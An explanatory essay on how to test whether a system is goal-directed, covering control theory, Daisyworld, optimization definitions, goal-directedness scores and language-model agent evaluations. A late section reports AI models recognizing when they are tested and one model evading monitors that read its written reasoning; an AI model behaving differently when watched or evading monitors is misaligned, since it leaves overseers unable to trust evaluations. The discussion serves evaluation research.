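In 2012, the philosopher Michael Trestman proposed a purely causal account that requires no inner representation of the goal. He accepted that a requirement like Nagel's excludes a swinging pendulum, but thought that other false cases remained. His own account requires "coherent" convergence on a result, which roughly means that the responses leading to the result must belong together causally. A lost parcel that reaches its address through a series of lucky accidents doesn't qualify. Coherence alone wouldn't exclude the ball, since gravity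 causes all its returns. If coherence requires a single shared mechanism, it could also exclude an animal that keeps warm through several separate ones, such as shivering and moving into the sun.

### Guidance from a surrounding field

McShea and Babcock, by contrast, count cases like the ball as goal-directed. In their field theory, a thing is goal-directed when a larger field around it guides it and so gives it persistence and plasticity. Their main example is a dung beetle that walks away from a dung pile, guided by polarized light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. By the same reasoning, gravity guides a rock to the bottom of a well, so Babcock and McShea call the rock minimally goal-directed.

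The theory is consistent but too broad for a tester's purposes. Under it, a swimmer carried out to sea by a rip current is moving in a goal-directed way, even while struggling to get back to shore. (Babcock and McShea add that the swimmer isn't acting as an agent, because the direction comes from outside.) The theory is also hard to apply to the trading program, whose holding is a number with no obvious field around it, and to a person who crosses a dark room by counting steps. Babcock and McShea's answer, which suits the walker better than the program, is that purely internal guidance would be fragile, because one stumble could ruin the whole route, and that a field can also lie inside an organism, as when broad activity in the brain directs a smaller motor center.

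Still, comparing the beetle with the rock shows why blocking a signal, as Powers did with his strip of cardboard, can help rule out passive settling. Light guides the beetle but food powers it, so a shield can remove the guidance while the beetle keeps walking. Gravity both powers and guides the rock, so the two can't be separated. A tester who blocks a signal should therefore make sure the system still has power. The distinction between guidance and power also gives sensible answers for the soaring bird, which guides itself but gets its power from outside, and for the float valve.

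### A steady push

A tester who cannot find the guiding signal can learn something by pushing steadily instead of giving a single flick. Suppose a fan blows sideways on the ball with a constant force F. The ball moves up the side until the slope balances the wind, and it stays there for as long as the fan runs. For small movements the bowl acts like a spring of stiffness k, so the ball stays displaced by

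x = F/k

In a round bowl, k is the ball's weight divided by the bowl's radius of curvature. If the radius is 20 cm and the wind pushes with a tenth of the ball's weight, the ball stays 2 cm from the bottom.

A proportional controller is a device whose action is proportional to the current error. Let d be the distance that the push would move the variable if the controller did nothing, and let G be the controller's gain, the amount of action per unit of error. Then x = d + u and u = −Gx, so

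x = d/(1 + G)

A proportional controller also leaves an error, because with no error it would take no action, and it can match a spring exactly. Suppose a weak spring holds a lever, and a steady push moves the lever 10 cm. Adding a second spring nine times as stiff reduces the movement to 1 cm, and so does adding a motor with a gain of 9. An observer therefore can't tell a stiff spring from a proportional controller by applying a steady push.

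An integrating controller keeps changing its action as long as any error remains. The model used earlier for disturbances of different speeds was of this kind, with du/dt = −x/τ. Under a steady push, its action stops changing only when the error x is zero. A spring can't hold x at zero against a steady push because it exerts no force at its resting position.

The table compares these systems with a well-stirred glass of ice water under steady heating.

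| System | While the push lasts | When the push ends | If the power fails during the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball or spring | Stays displaced by F/k | Returns directly | No change |
| Proportional controller | Stays displaced by d/(1 + G) | Returns directly | Moves the full distance d |
| Integrating controller | Returns completely | Jumps to the other side, then returns | Moves the full distance d |
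| Ice water | Stays at 0°C until the ice has melted | Stays at 0°C | Has no power supply to fail |

The middle of the test alone can't distinguish the ice water from the integrating controller, because neither leaves an error, even though the ice water only absorbs heat by melting. When the push ends, the integrating controller is still compensating for it, so the variable jumps by about d in the opposite direction and then recovers, while the ice water shows no such rebound.

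A false sensor reading distinguishes the stiff spring from the proportional controller. If the motor's sensor reports a position 1 cm too high, a motor with a gain of 9 lowers the lever by 0.9 cm. The springs have no sensor, so there is no reading to falsify and the lever doesn't move.

The tester also has to apply a steady push, because a passive system can recover fully from a brief one. Suppose a spoon stands in a jar of honey, with a spring connecting it to the wall. If someone slides the jar 10 cm, the honey drags the spoon along, and the spring slowly pulls it all the way back. This recovery follows the same equation as the integrating controller's. Pressing steadily on the spoon itself distinguishes the spring from the controller, because the spoon then stays displaced. For the trading program, a single forced purchase is already a steady push, since the extra shares remain until somebody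 sells them.

A single reading after one response time can't distinguish an integrating controller from a proportional controller with a gain of 1.7. The integrating controller still has 37% of the error left, the same fraction that the proportional controller would keep permanently. By three response times, the integrating controller's error is nearly gone, so a reading at that point can tell them apart.

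### Daisyworld

Andrew Watson and James Lovelock introduced a harder case, Daisyworld, in 1983. It is a simulated planet with black daisies, which warm the planet by absorbing sunlight, and white daisies, which cool it by reflecting sunlight. As the sun slowly brightens, changes in the two populations keep the planet's temperature within a range that suits the daisies, even though no daisy responds to the temperature of the planet as a whole.

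The mathematics is simple as long as both kinds survive. The area that one kind covers is steady when

growth rate × share of bare ground = death rate

Black and white daisies compete for the same bare ground and die at the same rate, so they must also grow at the same rate. Growth is fastest at 22.5°C and falls equally on either side. In a common version of the model, black patches are 10°C warmer than white ones, so the black patches must be at 27.5°C and the white at 17.5°C, however bright the sun is.

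With the usual settings, both kinds of daisy survive while the sun brightens enough to heat a lifeless planet from about 5 to 50°C. Meanwhile, Daisyworld's average temperature falls from about 26 to 19°C. A tester who took an average of 22.5°C as the candidate goal would find good but imperfect control, with a puzzling tendency to overcorrect. Measuring the temperature of each daisy patch would show that a lasting increase in sunlight leaves no error there. The populations behave like an integrating controller because they keep changing until growth and death balance.

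Daisyworld therefore differs from the ball, because sunlight powers it while local temperatures guide the growth of the daisies. A tester could make those temperatures misleading by heating one kind of daisy with lamps. No organism on the planet aims at a temperature, but this doesn't disqualify the planet, since goal-directedness doesn't require anything to have an aim in mind. It is fair to say that Daisyworld as a whole regulates its local temperatures. But its regulation depends on white daisies happening to cool the planet, and it has no way to respond if that changes.

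### Bottle caps and optimizing systems

AI safety researchers have had the same problem defining optimization. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, despite disturbances. The definition covers a computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at the same answer. A satellite doesn't qualify, because a nudge puts it in a new orbit and it doesn't tend to return to the old one.

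Flint accepts that a ball in a valley qualifies as an optimizing system, though only a weak one. A barrier on the slope would stop the ball, whereas a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The ball and robot together therefore withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone, but the difference is one of degree.

Flint also asks how easily a system's target can be changed. A tiny change to the robot's memory could send the ball somewhere else, but without a robot, changing where the ball rests means reshaping the valley. This test is practical for many machines, since a small turn of a thermostat's dial changes the temperature it maintains. It isn't decisive, because pulling one lever in a freight yard can divert a car that is rolling passively downhill onto a different siding.

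Daniel Filan introduced the bottle cap in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* as an objection to another definition, under which something optimizes for a result if there would be less of that result without it. Filan noted that a cap meets that definition because it keeps water in a bottle, but doesn't optimize anything. Flint's definition excludes the cap because a water molecule that gets outside shows no tendency to return, but it includes a lobster trap. Lobsters wandering around a tank eventually enter the trap and can't get out, so the tank moves from many possible arrangements to a few, even though the trap does nothing.

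Filan later found that the definition based on removal also misses some real optimizers. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes how to construct optimizers whose absence would not change the result. For example, a trading firm might keep a second program on standby. If a tester switches off the first, the second takes over and the holding stays on target, even though the first program alone had been keeping it there. A tester who uses removal as a disturbance should therefore look for backups.

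*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) instead defines optimization by internal structure. An optimizer must search through possibilities and pick those that do well by some objective, so a bottle cap isn't one. This criterion is clear but too strict for goal-directedness in general, because an integrating controller holds its variable against a steady push without searching through anything. An outside observer also can't easily tell whether a system is searching or following a rule that works well.

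### Numbers that sort themselves

Taining Zhang, Adam Goldstein and Michael Levin studied an even simpler system, a computer program that sorts a row of numbers. Each number follows its own rule for when to move, whereas ordinary sorting programs use one central procedure to move them all. The rows sorted themselves even when some numbers were defective and couldn't move, and more reliably than with ordinary programs. Sometimes a row became less sorted for a while as it worked around a defect. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin compared this to an animal moving away from its goal to get around an obstacle.

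The comparison depends partly on how the tester measures sorting. Suppose two neighbors swap places whenever the larger is on the left, and the row reads 3, 4, 1, 2. Two of the three neighboring pairs are in order. When 4 and 1 swap, the row becomes 3, 1, 4, 2, and only one neighboring pair is in order, so the row appears to have gone backward. But if we count all pairs, including numbers that aren't neighbors, the number of pairs in the wrong order has fallen from four to three. Every swap reduces that count by exactly one, so by this measure the row moves steadily downhill, like the ball.

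Some of the apparent detours could therefore be a product of the measure. A better test would compare rows with and without defects, starting from the same order, and check whether the extra backward moves appear only where they help get around a defect. The original experiments still show that rows with no central controller can recover from damage.

When numbers following two different sorting rules shared a row, those with the same rule tended to cluster for part of the run, although nobody had programmed them to. This doesn't yet show that clustering is a goal. A tester would have to separate the clusters and see whether they form again more often than the sorting alone would cause.

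### Starting, adjusting and stopping

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama argue that a state isn't a goal just because a system tends toward it. If it were, no system could fail, since wherever it ended up would be its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They also note that a goal normally stops driving behavior once it is satisfied, whereas the bottom of a bowl continues to attract a ball that has settled there.

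They require three things of goal-directed behavior. It has to start in relation to the goal. Someone who happens to find a €50 note on a walk wasn't walking toward it, but bending down to pick it up is goal-directed. The behavior must also be able to adjust to disturbances or switch to another method. Finally, it must stop in a meaningful way. The system should move on to something else after success, and after failure it should try again with a change, try another method or give up in favor of a different goal.

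Repetition alone doesn't show whether a system is goal-directed. A person may knock on a door several times because the first knock might go unheard, but a broken washing machine repeats the same cycle whatever the result. If a trading program tries a second exchange only after 50 rejected orders, a log that ends after 40 rejections would make it look as insensitive to results as the washing machine.

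One failure isn't enough to rule out goal-directedness, as an error by human infants shows. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and a baby of 8 to 12 months finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the baby watches. After a few seconds' delay, the baby often reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the whole episode meets their requirements, even though the single reach looks like a habit unrelated to the toy. The error requires a delay of about three seconds at 8 months and five at 10 months, so a tester who used only one delay could misjudge what the babies can do.

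Barandiaran and Rama would still exclude a robot that halts after its task, because success or failure makes no difference to the robot. They hold that only systems that maintain themselves have real goals, and that a failure must matter to the rest of the system's activity. This standard is stricter than the one used here and would exclude the homing torpedo. A tester can still use the observable part of their standard by recording when the activity starts, what changes after a failure, and whether the activity stops if someone else supplies the result, as it did for Russell's beetle.

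### Changing the consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a different strict test, defining agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it wouldn't adapt if someone widened the pipe. A firm that sets its prices for profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

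Their worked example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left finds it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities trade places. They also trade places if the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. A mouse that is after the cheese should switch to going left in both cases, once it has had a chance to learn about the change. A mouse that simply always turns right will not.

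This test is much harder to pass than the steady push. Suppose someone rewires an integrating controller so that its action has the opposite effect. The variable is now x = d − u, while the controller still follows du/dt = −x/τ, so the error grows instead of shrinking:

x(t) = x₀ · e^(t/τ)

After three response times, the error is about 20 times its original size. In a similar example from Kenton and colleagues, someone changes a room's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps switching it on as the room gets colder, so by their definition the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Daisyworld would also fail if white daisies began to warm the planet, because a brighter sun would then favor the daisies that add to the warming.

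### How long to wait

The result can change if the tester waits for the system to be redesigned or retrained. Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known that the heater cools the room. They treat machine learning the same way. Training adjusts a program's behavior to its consequences. Once developers freeze the program, it usually can't change, but retraining it under the new conditions would produce different behavior. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

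Suppose a fault at the exchange makes the trading program's sales count as purchases. The program has a response time of 20 milliseconds and starts with 10,000 extra shares. If nothing limits its orders, it will have about 200,000 extra shares after 60 milliseconds. A risk manager stops it a minute later, and the next day the programmers release a version that allows for the fault. A log of the first second shows a program that can't adapt. Over the whole week, the log shows the holding returning to its target even though the effect of every order was reversed, but that adaptation came from the risk manager and the programmers.

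If the slower process follows the simple recovery formula, the tester has to wait about three times that process's response time, rather than three times the program's. If the process has a response time of one day, an hour's test shows only 4% of the adaptation. Evolution can take many generations, so an experiment on one daisy or one snake won't reveal it. Strictly, Kenton and colleagues require the tester to measure behavior after all learning has settled, which could take infinitely many trials. If a system fails to adapt, the tester can therefore conclude only that it didn't adapt during the period observed.

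Waiting longer also makes the test easier to pass, because slower processes outside the system have time to adapt it. A bottle cap doesn't adapt to a wider bottle, but its manufacturer can make a wider cap, so the two together pass a test that the cap alone fails. To find the source of the adaptation, the tester can repeat the reversal with the slower process switched off, for instance by running the trading program in a simulation that the manager and programmers can't access. If the program still learns to reverse its orders, it can adapt by itself. Otherwise, the tester should attribute the adaptation to the larger system and report how long it took.

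## Deciding which goal the behavior supports

A mouse runs to the left end of a cage, where there is a piece of cheese. Once the tester has ruled out a sloping floor and other causes of passive settling, the tester can reasonably say that the run had a goal, but the goal may not have been the cheese. The mouse might prefer that side of the cage or be getting away from a noise on the right.

Behavior also depends on the information a system has, so more goals could explain the same behavior. A mouse that goes left may be seeking cheese it expects on the left or avoiding cheese it expects on the right. *General agents contain world models* (2025) relates a goal, a world model (the system's information about how its surroundings work) and a policy (its rule for choosing actions). Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, while inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from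 a policy and a world model. A tester who sees only the policy therefore has to control what the mouse can know, for example by letting it smell the cheese before every run.

### Goals with no object

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defined a goal as a relation to some other object or event. In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that the object may not exist. A knight searching for the Holy Grail has a goal, but if there is no Grail, he can never stand in a relation to it. Philosophers call this the problem of the missing goal-object.

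The problem is smaller if a goal is a state that behavior tends to bring about, because the state "the knight holds the Grail" can guide a search even if it never occurs. But the tester still can't calculate persistence or equifinality, because the Grail has no location from which to measure the knight's distance. The tester can instead change the knight's information. If he is seeking the Grail, he should head for a chapel where it is rumored to be, go elsewhere if the chapel is empty, and end his search if he finds a convincing forgery. A knight who just enjoys travel would ignore the rumor and keep riding after finding the forgery.

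### Several goals and finer descriptions

Many systems pursue more than one goal. Suppose the trading program tries to hold 1,000 shares and keep its fees low. After a forced purchase, it sells most of the extra shares but stops at 1,300 because selling the rest would cost too much in fees. A tester who looks only at the number of shares will see a lasting error and may blame weak control. Lowering the fees would reveal the second goal, because the program should then sell more of the 300 extra shares.

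Candidate goals can also differ only in detail. Rajcic and Søgaard compare the goal of winning a tennis match with that of winning it within a certain number of minutes. Each optional condition doubles the number of candidates, so ten conditions give 1,024 possible goals.

Two such goals lead to different behavior only where the extra condition matters. A player who is comfortably ahead as the time limit approaches might take risks to finish early, which would make no sense if she only wanted to win. The tester can stop before separating all 1,024 candidates, once the remaining ones predict the same behavior in every situation the tester cares about.

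### Scoring a goal by its predictions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical way to compare candidate goals. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps predict the system's behavior. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a hypothesis about a system's goal predicts its actions than the assumption that it chooses at random.

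The tester first states the goal as a utility, a number for each outcome that is higher for outcomes the system is supposed to favor. For the mouse, cheese might count as +1 and no cheese as −1. The tester then needs to know what pursuing this utility would look like at every level of skill. For each average utility that a system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal. With a single choice, this policy selects action d with probability

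p(d) = e^(βU(d)) / Σ e^(βU(d′))

where U(d) is the expected utility of the action and the sum covers all available actions. The number β represents skill. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the system picks the best action more and more reliably. The tester uses the β that best predicts the recorded actions. With n available actions, the score is

MEG = average of ln p(d) − ln(1/n)

Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 90% of the time. The best model does the same, with β = 1.10. Its average log-probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or −0.325. This is −H(0.9), where H is the entropy of the choice. A coin flip gives ln 0.5, or −0.693, so

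MEG = ln 2 − H(0.9) = 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.37 nats

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0 nats, one that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. The score also measures how strongly the behavior supports the cheese hypothesis over random choice. Ten independent runs by a mouse that goes toward the cheese 90% of the time would typically favor the cheese hypothesis by a factor of about 40.

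Small samples inflate the score, because the tester fits β to the same runs β is then used to predict. Over ten runs, a mouse that chooses at random will average about 0.05 nats instead of 0. The score also doesn't distinguish seeking a goal from avoiding it, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a tester who dislikes this could make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance.

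MEG is useful for comparing goals because doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, and a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. But the score is misleading if the tester counts the system's own actions as outcomes. If "selling at noon" is an outcome, for example, a program that sells a hundred shares at noon every day gets the highest possible score for pursuing it.

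The goal that best predicts a system's behavior may not be its real goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested simulated agents that moved across a small grid toward a goal region while avoiding a cliff. Each agent followed the best possible policy. When the researchers widened the goal region from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 nats, because more policies could succeed. They also used a neural network to search for the utility that best predicted the same behavior, and its score stayed between about 32 and 35 nats. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal covering only those squares predicted their moves better than the goal they had been given. Blocking the nearest squares would show whether an agent will go to the others.

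MacDermott and colleagues also proved that a system will look at least as directed at a means as at its end when all of the system's influence on the end passes through the means. For example, if pressing a lever turns on a light, and only the light releases food, a rat that works for food will score at least as high for the light as for the food. The tester can tell which goal the rat has by disconnecting the light from the food and giving the rat time to learn about the change.

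### What finer time steps do to the score

MEG adds up the evidence from every choice in a series, so its maximum score rises with the number of choices. A tester can raise that maximum just by dividing the same movement into shorter steps.

The table shows two examples over 1,000 seconds. A beetle picks a direction once, with a 90% chance of choosing correctly, and then walks straight. A swimming cell moves randomly but drifts toward food, with the same directionality time of 100 seconds as in the earlier example. In both cases, the utility is the number of steps toward the goal minus the number away from it, and the score uses only the direction of each step.

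| Steps in the record | Length of a step | Beetle, total | Beetle, per step | Cell, total | Cell, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 s | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 100 s | 3.7 | 0.37 | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 10 s | 37 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 1 s | 368 | 0.37 | 3.2 | 0.0032 |

The beetle makes only one choice, but its total grows without limit because the calculation counts every step as a new choice. The error is worse in a single record, where a beetle that picks its direction by chance and happens to walk toward the sugar scores 693 nats over 1,000 steps. To correct this, the tester can replace the random chooser with a null model that picks its first direction at random and then keeps to it, and have the goal model keep to its first direction too. Only the first step then distinguishes the two models, and the beetle's score is 0.37 nats at any step length.

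The cell's total levels off because its random motion gives it new chances to go the wrong way. As the steps get shorter, the total approaches the length of the record divided by the product of π and the directionality time. A fast cell and a slow one therefore produce the same amount of evidence over the same number of directionality times. A per-step score would not show this, since it falls toward zero as the steps get shorter. Testers who compare systems of different speeds should report the total, the step length and the directionality time.

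### Unable or unwilling

A low score may only mean that the system lacks the ability to reach its goal. Suppose a mouse has such a poor sense of smell that it can identify the right direction only 60% of the time. If it always follows its nose, its MEG is 0.02 nats, even though it is doing everything it can to find the cheese.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate willingness from capability by measuring the capability first. They define goal-directedness as

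GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its capabilities allow − random performance)

A system that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, and one that performs no better than chance scores 0. The mouse with the poor nose scores (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.5), or 1.

The researchers tried this on eight language models in the spring of 2025. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two virtual blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used the errors from this simpler task to simulate how tall the towers would be if the model measured as carefully when building.

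With five blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough that it should average 17.2 cm, but its towers average only 16.65 cm. Its GD is 1.65/2.2, or 0.75.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Most models scored below 1, the score for full goal-directedness, on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to it. Both also scored very high on planning and building two towers of similar height, a task that no model performed perfectly. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but no better than the others at the whole task, which lowered its score.

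The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but not to the level its capabilities allowed. All these models are now well out of date, but the method still applies to any system whose task a tester can divide into parts.

The GD measure works only if the system tries its hardest on the separate parts. A model that is careless on those too will seem less capable than it is, and its GD will be too high. Knowing how to combine the parts is also a capability, although Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always understood what to do. They measured only how strongly models pursued the goal stated in the instructions. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, for instance, which conflicts with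 measuring a block ten times. A low GD is therefore evidence that the system pursues the stated goal weakly, not that it has no goal.

### Can the measurement be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard use several imaginary cases to argue that no such score measures an objective property. In one, which resembles the search for the Grail, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese. Its MEG score would be zero whatever it did, so the score can't show whether the mouse was looking for cheese.

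In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random movement and a perfect pursuit of the black hole then look the same. The mouse's choices change its path but not where it ends up, so whether it affects the outcome depends on how the outcome is described. A tester could add an escape route to this imaginary cage, and if the mouse took it, that would show it wasn't seeking the black hole.

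In the third, more realistic case, two mice look for the same cheese, and each can see what the other does. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. MEG requires a causal diagram without loops, but here each mouse's decision affects the other's. Game theory can handle some such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

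Trading programs pose the same problem, because they constantly respond to one another. A tester can stop the two-way influence between mice by replacing one of them with a decoy that follows a fixed script. This shows how the real mouse responds to each of the decoy's moves, although it might behave differently with a partner that responds to it.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a score for how well a model fits may still have practical value. The fit can also be tested, because a candidate goal has to predict behavior the tester hasn't yet seen. Moving the cheese, as in the example from Kenton and colleagues, separates "seeks cheese" from "prefers the right". Suppose the tester puts the cheese on the left for ten runs, and the mouse goes left in nine of them. If each hypothesis gives its favored direction a probability of 0.9, these runs are 9⁸, or about 43 million, times more likely under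 "seeks cheese". Two people who disagree about whether goals are objective can still agree on that ratio. The test doesn't show that cheese is the mouse's exact goal, since a third hypothesis, such as "seeks anything that smells of milk", would have predicted the runs equally well.

### A useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested for competing goals directly in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. They then reflected the map, rotated it by 90°, swapped its rows with its columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance, so it evidently wasn't following a simple habit such as "go right", which would have failed on the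 reflected maps.

The agent did respond to an object that was irrelevant to its task. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Only about 3% of all its moves were non-optimal, and it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs.

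A tester should compare the 75% with the chance rate, which is about 50% on an open floor. Another experiment placed a useless key on one of two equally short routes. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs, and its success rate was 71%, compared with 76% on identical maps without a key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The key may be a weak second goal, or the agent may sometimes have misunderstood its task. Telling the agent that the key is useless would help to separate these explanations.

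Capability was a problem here too. On average, 97% of the agent's moves were optimal on the smallest grids but only 79% on the largest. To find out whether the agent was pursuing the goal with a faulty map, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that read the model's internal activity, to recover its map of the grid. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it reconstructed the walls poorly.

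On average, 57.9% of the agent's non-optimal moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. This would be expected if many of its mistakes came from poor information about the grid rather than a lack of interest in the goal. But some wrong moves will be optimal on an imprecise map by chance, and the agent's moves generally fitted the true grid better than the reconstructed one. Directly changing the internal activity in a single layer of the model also had no effect on the agent's moves, so the probe results don't establish that the agent was using the reconstructed map.

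Rajcic and Søgaard had less success with probes. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Their probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probing in general, because Arghal and colleagues probed a network's activity while it worked on a task, and activity may be much easier to interpret than weights.

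### Predicting behavior in new conditions

A tester usually wants to know a system's goal to predict what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that such prediction can be impossible even if the tester knows the goal. The proof assumes that the agent chooses whatever its world model predicts will serve the goal best, and that this model is correct for the conditions in which the tester observed the agent.

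One example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Among the patients observed so far, A helps 40% and B helps 60%, and the AI knows this. It has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients had naturally. In one world model that fits all the observations, A would help 20% of these patients and B would help 80%. In another that fits equally well, A would help 80% and B would help 40%. The models disagree about what happens when the drug changes someone's blood pressure, which nobody has yet observed, so the tester can't predict which treatment the AI will choose.

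The uncertainty shrinks if the new conditions were already common. In this example, the AI's expected advantage for B over A must lie within 1 − q of the observed value

(share of all patients who had the new blood pressure and recovered with B) − (the same share with A)

where q is the share of patients who already had that blood pressure. With q = 0.4, the shares are 0.4 and 0.2, so the advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. If 90% of patients had already had that blood pressure, and B had helped all of them and A half, the range would be 0.35 to 0.55, and the AI would certainly choose B.

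Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the range. The tester can't rule out any choice if the agent knows that something has changed but not how, or if the agent pursues a private substitute for the goal and the tester doesn't know how the two are related. If the substitute agrees with the real goal at least 90% of the time when patients recover, the range in the medical example is −0.64 to 0.82.

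These are worst-case limits, since they allow every world model that fits the data, however contrived. A tester with good reason to expect a simple world model can predict more. The results still support testing a system under conditions as close as possible to those in which its goal will matter.

### Systems that recognize a test

Some AI systems can tell when they are in a test. In such a system, the goals "complete the task honestly" and "look honest when someone is checking" would produce the same behavior in every test the system recognizes. Even a trading program could respond differently to a simulated exchange because the simulator's time stamps are too regular.

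GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, already showed this problem. The trade news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs that the model recognized it was being tested in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length. The AI news site Transformer quoted Apollo's conclusion that the model's low rate of misbehavior was therefore not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. OpenAI also acknowledged in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

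Suppose a tester watches 300 runs and sees no misbehavior. If the runs are independent and resemble ordinary use, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If the system recognized 41% of the runs as tests, only about 177 count, and the limit rises to 1.7%. Even 1.7% is optimistic, because a system may recognize a test without writing anything that reveals it.

The tester can also vary how easy it is for the system to recognize a test. One version of a task might contain obvious signs of a test, such as made-up company names, while another uses real files and an ordinary request. If behavior differs and the task is otherwise the same, the system's candidate goal has to include something about being watched. If behavior is the same, the system may have the same goal in both versions, or it may have recognized both as tests.

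## The tests applied to plants

Researchers have measured gravitropism, the turning of a shoot or root in response to gravity, in enough detail to try most of these tests on it. If a potted seedling is tipped onto its side and left there, its shoot bends until the tip points up again, which takes a few hours. The candidate goal is an upright shoot, and the disturbance is the tilt. The bending counts as compensation if the plant's own activity produces it.

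### How a shoot rights itself

Some cells along a shoot contain dense grains of starch. When the shoot tips over, the grains slide to the new bottom of each cell. The growth hormone auxin then builds up on the lower side of the shoot, that side grows faster, and the shoot bends upward.

By itself, this response would make the shoot miss its goal. Each part of the shoot responds to its own angle, and the base is still leaning when the tip reaches vertical, so the base would keep bending and carry the tip past vertical. The tip would then bend back, and the shoot would swing from side to side. Something like this happens in thale cress stems that lack two motor proteins. They reach vertical in about 80 minutes, as normal stems do, but then overshoot in one direction and then the other.

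A normal shoot starts to straighten near the tip while the base is still bending, until only the base is curved. Bastien, Bohr and colleagues (2013), in *Unifying model of shoot gravitropism reveals proprioception as a central feature*, compared this movement in 11 species of flowering plants and concluded that gravity sensing alone can't explain it. A shoot must also sense its own curvature, which they call proprioception. In their model, the curvature C at any point on the shoot changes at the rate

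dC/dt = −β sin A − γC

where A is the shoot's angle from vertical at that point, β is its sensitivity to gravity and γ is its sensitivity to curvature. The gravity term bends the shoot for as long as it leans, and the curvature term unbends it for as long as it is curved. Near the tip, the gravity term fades as the shoot approaches vertical, so the curvature term takes over and the tip straightens.

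The outcome depends on one number, B = βL/γ, where L is the length of the part that can bend. If B is small, the shoot straightens too soon and stays leaning. If B is above 2.8, the model predicts that the shoot will bend past vertical.

Bastien, Guayasamin and colleagues (2018), in *Coupled ultradian growth and curvature oscillations during gravitropic movement*, tested this prediction on wheat coleoptiles, the sheaths that protect a seedling's first leaf. They laid 54 seedlings on their sides and kept 62 upright for comparison, all in darkness so that light couldn't guide them, and photographed them every 15 minutes for 24 hours. The tilted tips reached vertical in one to three hours. The model predicted 16 overshoots, but only 5 seedlings overshot. Wheat therefore controls its posture better than the two sensitivities can explain, and the researchers could not identify what else is involved.

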